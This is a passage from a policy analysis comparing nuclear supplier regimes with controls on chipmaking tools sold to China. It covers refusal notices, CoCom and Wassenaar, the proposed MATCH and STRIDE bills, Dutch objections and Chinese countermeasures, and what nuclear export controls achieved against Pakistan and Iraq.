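### Two suppliers and one buyer

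Suppose two countries make the same machine and a third wants to buy it. The order is worth 6 points to a country that supplies it alone, or 3 points to each supplier if they share it. Selling the machines to the buyer also makes each supplier less safe, which it counts as a loss of 4 points, whoever made the sale. The first number in each cell below is the first supplier's result.

| | Second supplier refuses | Second supplier sells |
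|---|---|---|
| **First supplier refuses** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **First supplier sells** | 2, −4 | −1, −1 |

Each government does better by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the other refuses, and −1 instead of −4 if the other sells. If neither can rely on the other to refuse, both sell, and each gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

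Repeated dealings encourage restraint. Suppose a similar order comes up every year, and a supplier that finds itself undercut sells freely from then on. A government that cheats gains 2 points in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so its gain is gone by the end of the third year. But if it can keep its sales secret for three years, it gains 6 points, which take six more years to wipe out. Restraint therefore depends heavily on how soon suppliers learn about one another's sales.

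The problem changes if the suppliers disagree about the danger. Suppose the second country thinks the buyer's machines will harm it by only 1 point. It then gets 2 points when both sell and 0 from joint restraint, so it does not want an agreement. The first country could offer compensation, but joint restraint gives it only 1 point more than both selling, and the second country would want at least 2. A threat looks better to the first country, because it loses nothing if the second gives in. Much of the quarrel over chipmaking tools is about whether the allies are tempted to cheat on a shared aim or do not share it.

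### Refusal notices

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's system suits suppliers that broadly agree about the danger. When a member refuses a licence for an item on the dual-use list, it confidentially notifies the other members. According to the group, they should consult the government that refused before approving the same sale. The members adopted this procedure in 1992, along with the dual-use list.

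Suppose a German firm wants to sell a precision machine tool to a trading company abroad. German officials discover that the company's supposed factory does not exist, refuse the licence and circulate a notice. The company then tries an Italian manufacturer. Italian officials find the notice when they check the application, ask Berlin about it, learn that there is no factory and probably refuse too.

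Italy still makes the decision, because members license exports under their own laws. The group never votes on a licence, and no member can veto another's sale. France insisted on this in the 1970s because it did not want to repeat CoCom's vetting of individual exports.

Notices reduce both kinds of uncertainty in the two-supplier example. The second supplier knows that the first has held back, so fear of losing the order gives it less reason to sell. It also knows that the first supplier is watching for a sale. The trigger-list guidelines have a similar rule for more serious cases. While members consult about a buyer that may have broken its promises, none should undermine another member's measures against that buyer.

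The system has gaps. If officials talk a firm out of a sale before it applies for a licence, they issue no denial and so send no notice. A buyer can change the specification or order through a front company, and the next government may not recognise the request. Suppliers outside the group do not receive the notices. The procedure also allows a member to go ahead with a sale after consulting the others.

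Similar rules already cover part of the trade in chipmaking tools. Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, a member state must consult before approving a transaction that another member has refused, and must explain its decision to the other members if it goes ahead. If Germany had blocked a sale of lithography parts, the Netherlands would have to consult it before approving an essentially identical one. But the United States and Japan are outside that system. All four countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members report refusals but have no duty to consult before approving a sale.

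### Fuel for Tarapur and turbines for Bushehr

When suppliers disagree about export conditions, a buyer refused by one can turn to another, as India did to fuel its two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. An American company built the reactors in the 1960s, and the United States agreed to fuel them. The American law of 1978 ended that arrangement because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. France took over the supply in 1982 with Washington's consent. France later began requiring full-scope safeguards too, and in the mid-1990s India bought fuel from China, which had not yet joined the group.

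Russia, a member, then planned to sell fuel, citing the exception for supplies that a plant needs for safety. In December 2000 the great majority of members told it that the sale would be inconsistent with its commitments. Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 anyway, and the group had no penalty to impose.

Russia also took on the reactor at Bushehr in Iran, which a West German company had left unfinished after the 1979 revolution and Germany would not help complete. Iran had accepted full-scope safeguards, so the guidelines permitted the sale, and the United States could only press the suppliers one by one. It persuaded Ukraine, where the firm Turboatom was going to make the turbines, to withdraw in 1998 in return for a nuclear cooperation agreement. A Russian manufacturer made the turbines instead.

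Pressure on the Netherlands would work better than pressure on Ukraine did, at least for EUV machines, because no other country could fill the order. It would work less well for etching tools, which several countries make.

### The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, and left Dutch and Japanese firms free to take some of the business. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said that month that he expected an agreement with allies in the near term.

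American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on 27 January 2023. They published no text, so outsiders had to infer its terms from the national rules that followed. Japan's rules took effect 177 days later, on 23 July, and the first Dutch rules took effect after 217 days, on 1 September. ASML could still deliver machines until the end of the year under licences it had already obtained.

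Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy machines, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders, mostly for less advanced machines, that had been delayed while it supplied other customers. That probably explains much of the increase, but Chinese buyers also had good reason to hurry. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer immersion models, after press reports that Washington had asked for shipments to stop early.

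Whatever the number of extra machines, the delay had a lasting effect because an immersion machine can work for decades. A nuclear supplier that took a year to implement a new rule might let through a few shipments of parts, but the Dutch delay covered complete machines, which buyers could store or install before the deadline.

### The foreign direct product rule in use

The United States could also act without its allies' consent, through the foreign direct product rule. In 2020, BIS used the rule to extend American controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although it made the chips in Taiwan.

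BIS later used the rule to punish a firm for undercutting. Only three companies make hard disk drives in quantity, and two of them stopped selling to Huawei in 2020. The third, Seagate, decided the rule did not cover its drives and became Huawei's only supplier, shipping it more than 7 million. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which by BIS's estimate was more than twice its profit on those sales. In the two-supplier example, a penalty of more than 2 points also removes the gain from selling alone.

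In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to a wide range of chipmaking tools. Under the new version, a foreign-made tool can need an American licence if it contains a single chip made with American technology, as almost all modern machines do. BIS exempted more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

BIS exempted the two allies that had adopted similar controls. Washington could withdraw the exemption, however, and both governments knew this when they discussed further restrictions. The Dutch controls were therefore only partly voluntary, although Dutch officials also had security concerns of their own.

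### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress proposed to turn this implied threat into a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) came on 2 April, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Each bill has sponsors from both parties.

The bills would require allied supplier governments to stop all sales of certain tools to China and a few other countries, whoever the customer is. These tools include all immersion DUV machines, even older models. Allies would also have to stop exporting or servicing any kind of tool for advanced Chinese-owned fabs, and for every plant belonging to Chinese toolmakers or to Huawei, SMIC and some other named companies. The Senate bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software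 updates and training.

| Days after enactment | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Begin talks with the allied governments |
| 60 | Identify the tools and plants covered |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
| 150 | Report which allies have matching controls, and impose American controls on the others' tools |
| Up to 240 | Do the same, if they have used a single extension of up to 90 days |

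As introduced, the Senate and House bills set the same 150-day deadline and allow the same extension, but only if an ally is already taking concrete steps. Under the Senate bill, however, before acting, officials must certify for each ally that diplomacy has failed. The bill also describes a negotiated agreement with positive incentives as the "best and most sustainable path". The House bill omits that statement and would expire after five years.

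The deadline is tight by the standard of 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands each took more than 150 days to put their rules into effect after agreeing to act. Both would have met a 240-day deadline. The sponsors are evidently worried about stockpiling, since officials who want the extension must explain how they are preventing it.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to that ally's tools. These controls could cover a machine with any American content, or with a chip presumed to come from American technology or equipment. The department could also restrict the American parts that a foreign toolmaker buys. ASML gets light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer, so it could not easily ignore such a restriction. The department could lift the controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later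 weakened its controls.

The bills contain safeguards against ineffective controls and harm to allies. For tools that the bills do not list by name, officials must check whether China or another restricted country already makes enough of a comparable product to meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand. Chinese-made immersion machines would fall far short of that threshold, since about five are planned for 2026 and Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. The bills also address foreign-owned fabs, and the Senate version exempts existing fabs in China from the countrywide ban if a company from outside the restricted countries owns and runs them. That would give Samsung and SK Hynix a statutory basis for at least part of the exemption they lost in 2025, although BIS could still require licences under its other powers.

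The bill's supporters mainly argue that it would close gaps between the allies' rules and treat firms fairly. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the Republican who introduced the Senate version, says that controls should apply uniformly to American and allied firms. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a release from Congressman Baumgartner's office, Representative Jefferson Shreve says that China exploits any difference between the allies' rules. Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor, says in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive that the bill reinforces diplomacy. His claim is reasonable in that a deadline may make allies take negotiations more seriously, but they would be negotiating about how to comply rather than whether to.

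### The defence bill

Supporters improved the bill's chances by seeking to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that an effort to add it and two other export-control measures was under way in July. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month, mostly along party lines, but the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

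On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that his approval was the last the measures needed to join the package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and expected to release the combined text within days.

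The negotiators had softened one provision. Faisal reports that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier versions would have banned such servicing outright. Chinese fabs could keep their machines running if officials granted permission freely, but refusal would have nearly the same effect as the original ban.

As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package. It could still be removed, since in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip measure taken out of the defence bill.

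### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill for months before it publicly objected in November 2026, calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. He opposed unilateral decisions that affect other countries and insisted that the Netherlands would decide its own export controls, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

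The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, citing Reuters). He thought the bill would also hurt chip industries in other European countries, at a time when Europe could not let itself fall behind in semiconductors. If Congress passed it anyway, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it.

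Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma's priority was to get the bill out of the defence package, because its inclusion made it much more likely to pass soon. Ten Dutch members of parliament proposed that the government urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel between allies, but their account fits the one from Reuters.

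ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk. The Dutch government says little about money in its public case, but any government would find it hard to accept a loss of that size on another country's orders.

The Dutch government's record weakens the suggestion that it cares only about trade. It has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. It tightened its controls on immersion machines in 2023 and 2024, and extended controls to some measuring and inspection equipment in 2025. According to Stan, it usually complained about American pressure and then gave way. The new law would cover the older immersion machines and routine servicing, and the Dutch and American governments disagree about how dangerous these are.

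### China's countermeasures

A toolmaker that obeys the United States also has to consider how China might respond. On 7 April 2026, less than a week after the House bill appeared, China's State Council issued regulations against what it regards as unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. According to People's Daily Online, the regulations entitle China to take countermeasures when such jurisdiction harms its sovereignty, security or development interests.

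China had already punished at least one foreign company for complying with another country's rules. In 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its "unreliable entity list" after accusing it of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law largely bars goods from that region because of concerns about forced labour. PVH could not fully satisfy both governments, and a toolmaker that stopped servicing Chinese fabs on American orders could face the same conflict.

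China would find it awkward to punish ASML directly, because Chinese fabs still need its machines and engineers. It has applied more pressure through materials. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their first rules on immersion machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of tools. Toyota reportedly feared losing minerals it needed to make cars.

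Nuclear suppliers rarely faced this kind of retaliation. Pakistan and Iran could complain about refusals, but neither could shut down a supplier's car industry in response. Retaliation makes undercutting more attractive, because the country that refuses loses more than the sale. It also gives suppliers a reason to act together, since China would find it harder to single out one of them. American officials have offered allies little protection against it. Promising to share scarce minerals, or to compensate firms that China punishes, would be among the more useful incentives under the Senate bill.

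### The Netherlands compared with France in 1975

The Netherlands is about as important to an agreement on chipmaking tools as France was to an agreement among nuclear suppliers in 1975. The other suppliers needed France because it could sell reprocessing plants to anyone they refused. The United States needs the Netherlands because ASML makes nearly all advanced lithography machines.

The American bargaining positions in the two cases are very different. Kissinger had no law that could make French firms follow American rules, so he promised France common decisions, no pressure and little interference with earlier contracts. The MATCH Act would offer the Dutch none of these assurances. It sets a deadline, authorises pressure on individual countries and restricts the servicing of machines that ASML sold years ago.

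The governments also view the danger differently. French leaders in the mid-1970s disagreed about whether proliferation was a threat. The Netherlands already withholds its most sensitive machines but disagrees with Washington about how far to extend the restrictions, and that disagreement should be easier to negotiate.

France accepted full-scope safeguards about sixteen years after the first London meeting. Supporters of the MATCH Act could fairly cite this delay as a warning, because Pakistan built its enrichment programme and Iraq got far with its own while the suppliers waited. If lithography controls depend on a lead that may shrink in the 2030s, waiting for allies to agree would use up time in which the controls could work.

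### Consensus or threat

The best American argument for acting before other suppliers agree is that somebody has to go first. The United States required full-scope safeguards by law in 1978, fourteen years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition. If American officials had waited for consensus, buyers would have faced weaker terms in the meantime. But the 1978 law mostly restricted American sales, so France fueled Tarapur instead, and Washington eventually accepted it. The MATCH Act would restrict foreign suppliers too, which would prevent that kind of substitution but would cause a far worse dispute.

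American firms also have a fair complaint, because they gave up Chinese customers in 2022 and foreign rivals served some of them for months afterward. A government will find it hard to sustain a policy that makes its own firms lose sales if allies' firms profit from it. The Dutch can answer that the United States has not been consistently strict either. In August 2025 Washington approved sales of two AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, and that November it suspended one of its export rules for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. A Dutch minister who gave up ASML's Chinese business could reasonably worry that an American president would later bargain away the controls that had required the sacrifice.

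An earlier attempt at coercion went badly. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American controls to European companies using American technology to make equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and several did, although Washington penalised them. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The Huawei rule of 2020 succeeded because TSMC depended on American tools and customers, and Taiwan's government did not tell it to resist. ASML also depends on American parts, so it would probably comply, but the Dutch government and the EU are starting to raise much the same objections as European governments did in 1982.

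Even a successful threat would give toolmakers a strong reason to replace American parts, which would weaken the next threat. It would also make it harder for American officials to learn what was happening. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and it relies on Dutch and Japanese authorities to check shipments, investigate front companies and pass on what they find. A government has reason to do this work well when it is enforcing its own rule, but it may do the minimum to enforce a rule it has publicly called a violation of its sovereignty.

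Consensus is the better method for EUV machines, because the suppliers already agree about them and the Netherlands enforces its own ban. It is less promising for older immersion machines, because the Dutch government doubts that the danger justifies the loss, and refusal notices don't change a supplier's estimate of the danger. A threat would probably bring controls faster there, provided that an American administration was willing to keep enforcing them. Washington could also try to narrow the disagreement by sharing intelligence about particular fabs and offering serious compensation, as the Senate bill recommends, though a 150-day deadline leaves little time for either.

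The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could adopt refusal notices for chipmaking tools whatever happens to the bill. Each would tell the others which sales it had refused and consult them before approving a similar one. None would have to change its control list or let the others vote on its licences, so the Dutch objection about sovereignty would hardly apply. The notices would not cover a tool that only one of the three controls, because the other two would have no licence to refuse. But if one ally refused an order and the buyer took it to another, the second ally would at least know why the first had refused.

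## Membership: a rule for every buyer or an embargo on a rival

Refusal notices help suppliers that already agree on whom to refuse. The toolmaking countries would have to decide whether to refuse buyers for their conduct or for their nationality before they could rely on the notices.

A conditional supplier group sets terms and lets its members sell to any buyer that meets them. The main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its *NSG FAQ* says the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and treats cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception. An embargo group denies certain goods to a named rival, whatever that rival promises about their use. The Western allies ran CoCom this way against the Soviet bloc.

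A condition that a buyer will never accept works much like an embargo, as Pakistan and Israel have found with full-scope safeguards. Unlike the target of an embargo, though, the buyer can end its exclusion by changing its conduct. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil had enrichment plants outside safeguards, and South Africa was building nuclear weapons. All three later opened their nuclear programmes to inspection, largely for domestic reasons, and joined the group between 1994 and 1996. By contrast, the Soviet Union could have got off CoCom's list only by ceasing to be a Communist power.

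### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The United States and its west European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It met in Paris, had no treaty, and grew to 17 members, made up of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept three lists, covering arms, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military uses. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell one of the more sensitive items to a Communist country.

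The Battle Act, a 1951 American law, threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts. The threat was serious while western Europe depended on American aid. But presidents used an exception in the law to keep aiding allies that had sold such goods to the bloc.

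The allies did not always agree about the target. During the Korean War they adopted stricter controls on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. After the war Britain saw little reason for the difference, and in 1957 it dropped the extra controls without American consent. Most of the other allies soon did the same. Like the Dutch government today, Britain feared China less than the United States did and had trade to lose.

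CoCom sometimes allowed sales with conditions. In the early 1970s Britain wanted to sell two large computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, and the United States agreed only after Britain accepted safeguards on how the institute would use them.

An embargo also needed officials who checked what exporters told them. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Its licence application described them as a simpler type that CoCom did not restrict. The allies learned of the sale only years after the first deliveries, when someone from the trading company involved reported it.

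CoCom's embargo lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, and CoCom closed in March 1994. Its atomic energy list passed to the NSG, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-proliferation organisation.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. According to its founding document, it is not directed against any state. Members control the listed goods through their own laws and report certain transfers to one another twice a year. Any member can block a change to the list, but not another member's sale. The arrangement now has 42 members, not including China.

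Russia has used its veto repeatedly since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia stopped several additions to the list in 2025, while smaller changes went through. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes. Just Security's description of the veto as a block on updates is therefore slightly too strong. The members can still maintain the old list, but they struggle to add new technologies that Russia wants left off.

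In 2024 American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or continuing without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Exclusion is awkward because the regime decides by consensus, but governments have found a way to continue without Russia by writing the blocked controls into their own laws, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one".

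The EU's dual-use regulation lets the European Commission update the EU list to reflect commitments member states have accepted in international groups. Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Commission counted the blocked controls as such commitments in its 2025 update. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the Commission announced further additions in September 2026, including equipment for inspecting EUV masks and tools that clean wafers one at a time.

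Listing an item only means that its exporter needs a licence, so a shared list does not by itself make the suppliers a conditional group or an embargo group. The Dutch list, for example, names no country, but it works as an embargo on China for EUV machines.

### The Soviet Union and China as nuclear suppliers

The nuclear suppliers that met in London in April 1975 were the Soviet Union and six governments that belonged to CoCom. Those six were restricting Soviet access to advanced computers while working with the Soviet Union on rules for nuclear exports.

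This was possible because the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so the new rules could not deny it one. It also had good reasons to stop other countries from getting one. In the 1950s it had helped China build nuclear plants and promised it a sample weapon, then withdrew its help as the two governments fell out. China tested its own bomb in 1964 and was soon an armed enemy on a very long border. Soviet leaders also feared a West German bomb. They generally required countries that bought Soviet reactors to send back the spent fuel, which contained plutonium.

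China came to the same position more slowly. It had helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold centrifuge magnets to Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. But China joined the NPT in 1992 and the Zangger Committee in 1997. In 1997 it also promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States then allowed American firms to sell it reactors. By the time it joined the NSG in 2004, China was planning a large nuclear power industry and faced a nuclear crisis in neighbouring North Korea.

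Neither country had to give up much. As nuclear-weapon states, both could join, and buy from other members, without opening their military plants.

### Whether chips offer a shared interest

The nuclear guidelines stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which Washington, Moscow and Beijing already have, whereas controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from getting technology that the United States and its allies have. Admitting China to a group with that purpose would be like admitting the Soviet Union to CoCom. Beijing treats the controls as an attack on its economy. According to Chow, it said in July 2026 that the measures proposed for the American defence bill threatened global supply chains.

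Both governments would presumably like to keep terrorists from using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, but that shared fear is a reason for joint controls on finished chips and model weights rather than on chipmaking tools.

Fear of losing control of advanced AI would justify joint limits on chipmaking tools, because the danger would come from systems that the great powers build themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is based on this idea. It would require far more of the United States than the nuclear guidelines do, since American developers would also have to accept limits and inspection. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything like it.

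China's growth as a toolmaker could eventually give it another interest in common with the other suppliers. If Chinese firms begin to export etching and deposition tools in quantity, a group without China will face an outside supplier that can fill the orders its members refuse, as France could when it was outside the Zangger Committee. China would then have sales to protect and perhaps some buyers of its own to worry about. For now this is a weak reason to invite China, because China is the buyer that the other suppliers most want to refuse.

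### The case for a group without China

In late 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published an early case for a new coalition, *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. It argues that Wassenaar is inadequate because Russia will not cooperate, members cannot enforce the rules, and Singapore, Israel and Taiwan do not belong. The paper cites China's national chip project of the 1990s, for which Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold tools before American regulators had finished discussing their own firms' applications. Members of the new coalition would notify one another of exports in advance and aim their controls at China's advanced chip industry.

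SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, has also asked for joint controls. In early 2021 it wrote to the incoming US commerce secretary to ask for an agreement among the producing countries in place of American controls. SEMI's *multilateral export controls* reports that buyers could find competitive non-American versions of nearly every type of tool and material it examined. SEMI's members have an interest in this argument, because a group that needs general agreement will probably restrict less than Washington would alone. SEMI also wants controls that "all major producing nations" apply. China was a minor producer in 2021, but the group may eventually have to include it to meet that standard.

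Just Security published a more ambitious plan in July 2026 for a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would cover chipmaking tools first and the rest of the supply chain later. Washington could reward members with better trade terms, as it has already done with Taiwan, whose trade agreement with the United States requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

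The plan's supporters argue that if allies adopted matching controls, the United States would no longer need to apply its own law to their firms. They say China could not then use its new regulations on extraterritorial jurisdiction against those firms. That may be legally correct, but China has other ways to retaliate, such as its export licences for gallium and germanium.

The breadth of the plan's aims is a harder problem. Its supporters want to limit China's production of ordinary chips for cars and refrigerators as well as advanced ones, partly to prevent economic coercion. Governments that block EUV exports to China because of military risks may not give up a much larger trade to protect their market share. South Korea would be an especially reluctant member, since Samsung and SK Hynix need tools for their fabs in China.

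### The STRIDE bill

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement Act* (2025), or STRIDE Act, would make this kind of coordination a duty of the State Department. It would require the secretary of state to seek common controls with other supplier governments on tools, components, servicing, design software and materials such as photoresist. It also calls for joint enforcement and for measures against "backfilling", or undercutting.

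The bill takes its list of "countries of concern" from an existing law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Accepting inspections would not exempt a Chinese fab, so the suppliers would form an embargo group, although each government would still issue its own licences.

As introduced in November 2025, the bill would also have penalized allies whose controls the secretary of state found inadequate. An American review board would have had 21 days to produce and carry out a plan. The secretary would have recommended how to apply the foreign direct product rule to the ally's products and which of its companies to put on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) adopted a substitute text and approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April. Just Security presents STRIDE as the incentive and the MATCH Act as the penalty.

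### The case for conditions that China could meet

An embargo gives a Chinese fab no reason to behave well, because it will be refused whatever it does. If suppliers sold on conditions, a fab that made only car chips would risk losing machines and servicing if it cheated. The supplier's engineers would also keep visiting, so the supplier would know more about Chinese production than it could learn from outside. Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would work on this principle.

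China could meet the suppliers' conditions without helping to write them. It would then have no veto, and the suppliers could tighten the terms as technology changed. Many countries buy nuclear equipment this way. But most of them had already accepted inspection under a treaty that offered them something in return, and China would probably regard rules written by its rivals as an insult.

If China helped write the rules, it would have more reason to keep them, but it would probably demand that American and Taiwanese fabs accept the same inspections. The NPT exempts states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 from mandatory inspections, but no treaty makes a similar division for chips. A Chinese veto would also be more damaging than Russia's veto in Wassenaar. Any performance limit would need regular revision, so a member that blocked every change could make the rules useless within a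 few years.

The strongest objection to either version is that the Chinese government directs much of the industry it would be making promises about. It could declare a fab civilian and then use it to supply the armed forces, and no inspectorate exists to detect this. Suppliers could reduce the risk by starting with a few older machines that need frequent servicing, but they would still be relying on a government they distrust.

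The suppliers' bargaining position also weakens over time. Chinese fabs might accept intrusive terms today to get reliable immersion machines, but once they can buy good ones at home, they will have little reason to show foreign inspectors their logs.

### Refusing and verifying

The choice between an embargo and a conditional rule determines what a supplier has to do.

| | Embargo | Conditional rule |
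|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Refuse | Verify |
| Work after the decision | Look for smuggling, front companies and substitute suppliers | Check how the buyer uses the machine for as long as it runs |
| Typical failure | A machine reaches the target through a third country | A machine sold for car chips makes AI chips |
| How the buyer can get the goods lawfully | It can't, unless the suppliers make an exception | By accepting the terms and keeping them |

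Refusing to sell takes less work at first, but the restrictions tend to spread to other goods. A government that stops selling complete machines soon has to consider restricting parts, repairs, chemicals and software, as the STRIDE bill does, because each of these helps the target manage without the machine.

Verification takes more work as sales accumulate. If Chinese firms kept buying about 90 immersion machines a year, as they did in 2024, and each machine lasted 20 years, inspectors would eventually have 1,800 to monitor. At 20 machines per fab, they would have 90 fabs to inspect, and visiting each one every three months would require 360 visits a year. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, so a new agency could manage the routine work, but it would also have to search for undeclared fabs, which would be much harder.

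Suppliers could use both methods, as Western governments did in 1975, when they belonged to both CoCom and the NSG. An embargo suits EUV machines, on which the suppliers already agree. Conditions suit older immersion machines better, because these need regular servicing that suppliers could withhold if a buyer broke the conditions. The United States would have to accept some Chinese production that it could now try to prevent, in exchange for information about what happens inside the fabs. So far, US proposals for these machines have moved towards refusing sales to the whole country.

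## What supplier controls have achieved: nuclear programmes and China's chip industry

Refusing a sale costs a supplier money, and policing the conditions of a sale takes years of work. Governments accept both in the hope that a dangerous buyer will end up less capable. Nuclear supplier controls can be judged on about fifty years of results. Controls on chipmaking tools are much newer, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from China.

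A control can be worth having even if it does not stop a country for good. It may delay a programme, or make it so expensive that the country builds less. It may also expose the programme, because a buyer who has to search for forbidden goods tends to attract attention.

Supplier controls may have stopped some countries from building nuclear weapons, but this is the hardest of their effects to prove. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since the suppliers met in 1975, apart from India, which had already tested a device. South Africa later dismantled its weapons. But the NPT, American alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back, and nobody knows how many would have gone ahead if suppliers had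 sold freely. The countries that did try are therefore better evidence of what the controls achieved.

### Pakistan's purchases

Pressure on suppliers did close one of Pakistan's routes to a nuclear weapon. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. Pakistan had no reactor of its own for making weapons plutonium until 1998.

Pakistan had more success with centrifuges. In 1976 British officials learned that it might be looking for an electrical component that suits centrifuges but also has many ordinary industrial uses. No control list covered the component, and officials were still discussing what to do in October 1978. One official at the Department of Trade doubted that a control would work and worried about other British exports, but he accepted it as the only practicable way to stop the sale. Britain then set out to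 persuade eleven other governments to control the component too. It believed that firms in five of those countries made it and that firms in the other six might be able to. Pakistan already had working centrifuges by 1978.

While the suppliers' group was dormant, each government decided for itself how to control such goods, so controls spread slowly and differed from country to country. This is the main harm Stewart attributes to the dormant years.

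His archival sources support his claim about the delay, but there were reasons besides France's reluctance to doubt that a meeting would have helped. British officials feared that the Soviet Union, a member of the group, would exploit an approach about Pakistan for political ends. Khan had also already brought the centrifuge designs to Pakistan, so even a well-organised group could probably only have slowed its purchases and made them more expensive.

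### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq exposed a different weakness in the guidelines, which was that their lists left out equipment useful for enrichment. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites during the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large undeclared enrichment effort. Part of it used a method that the United States had abandoned as wasteful after the Second World War, so few people were looking for it. Firms in countries that followed the guidelines had supplied much of the equipment, often legally, because it was not listed.

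The controls failed badly at detecting Iraq's programme, but they may have done more to delay it. Iraq worked on enrichment for most of a decade and spent heavily, yet it still did not have enough enriched uranium for one bomb when the war began. Poor management explains part of that, and analysts disagree about whether Iraq was one year or several years from a weapon.

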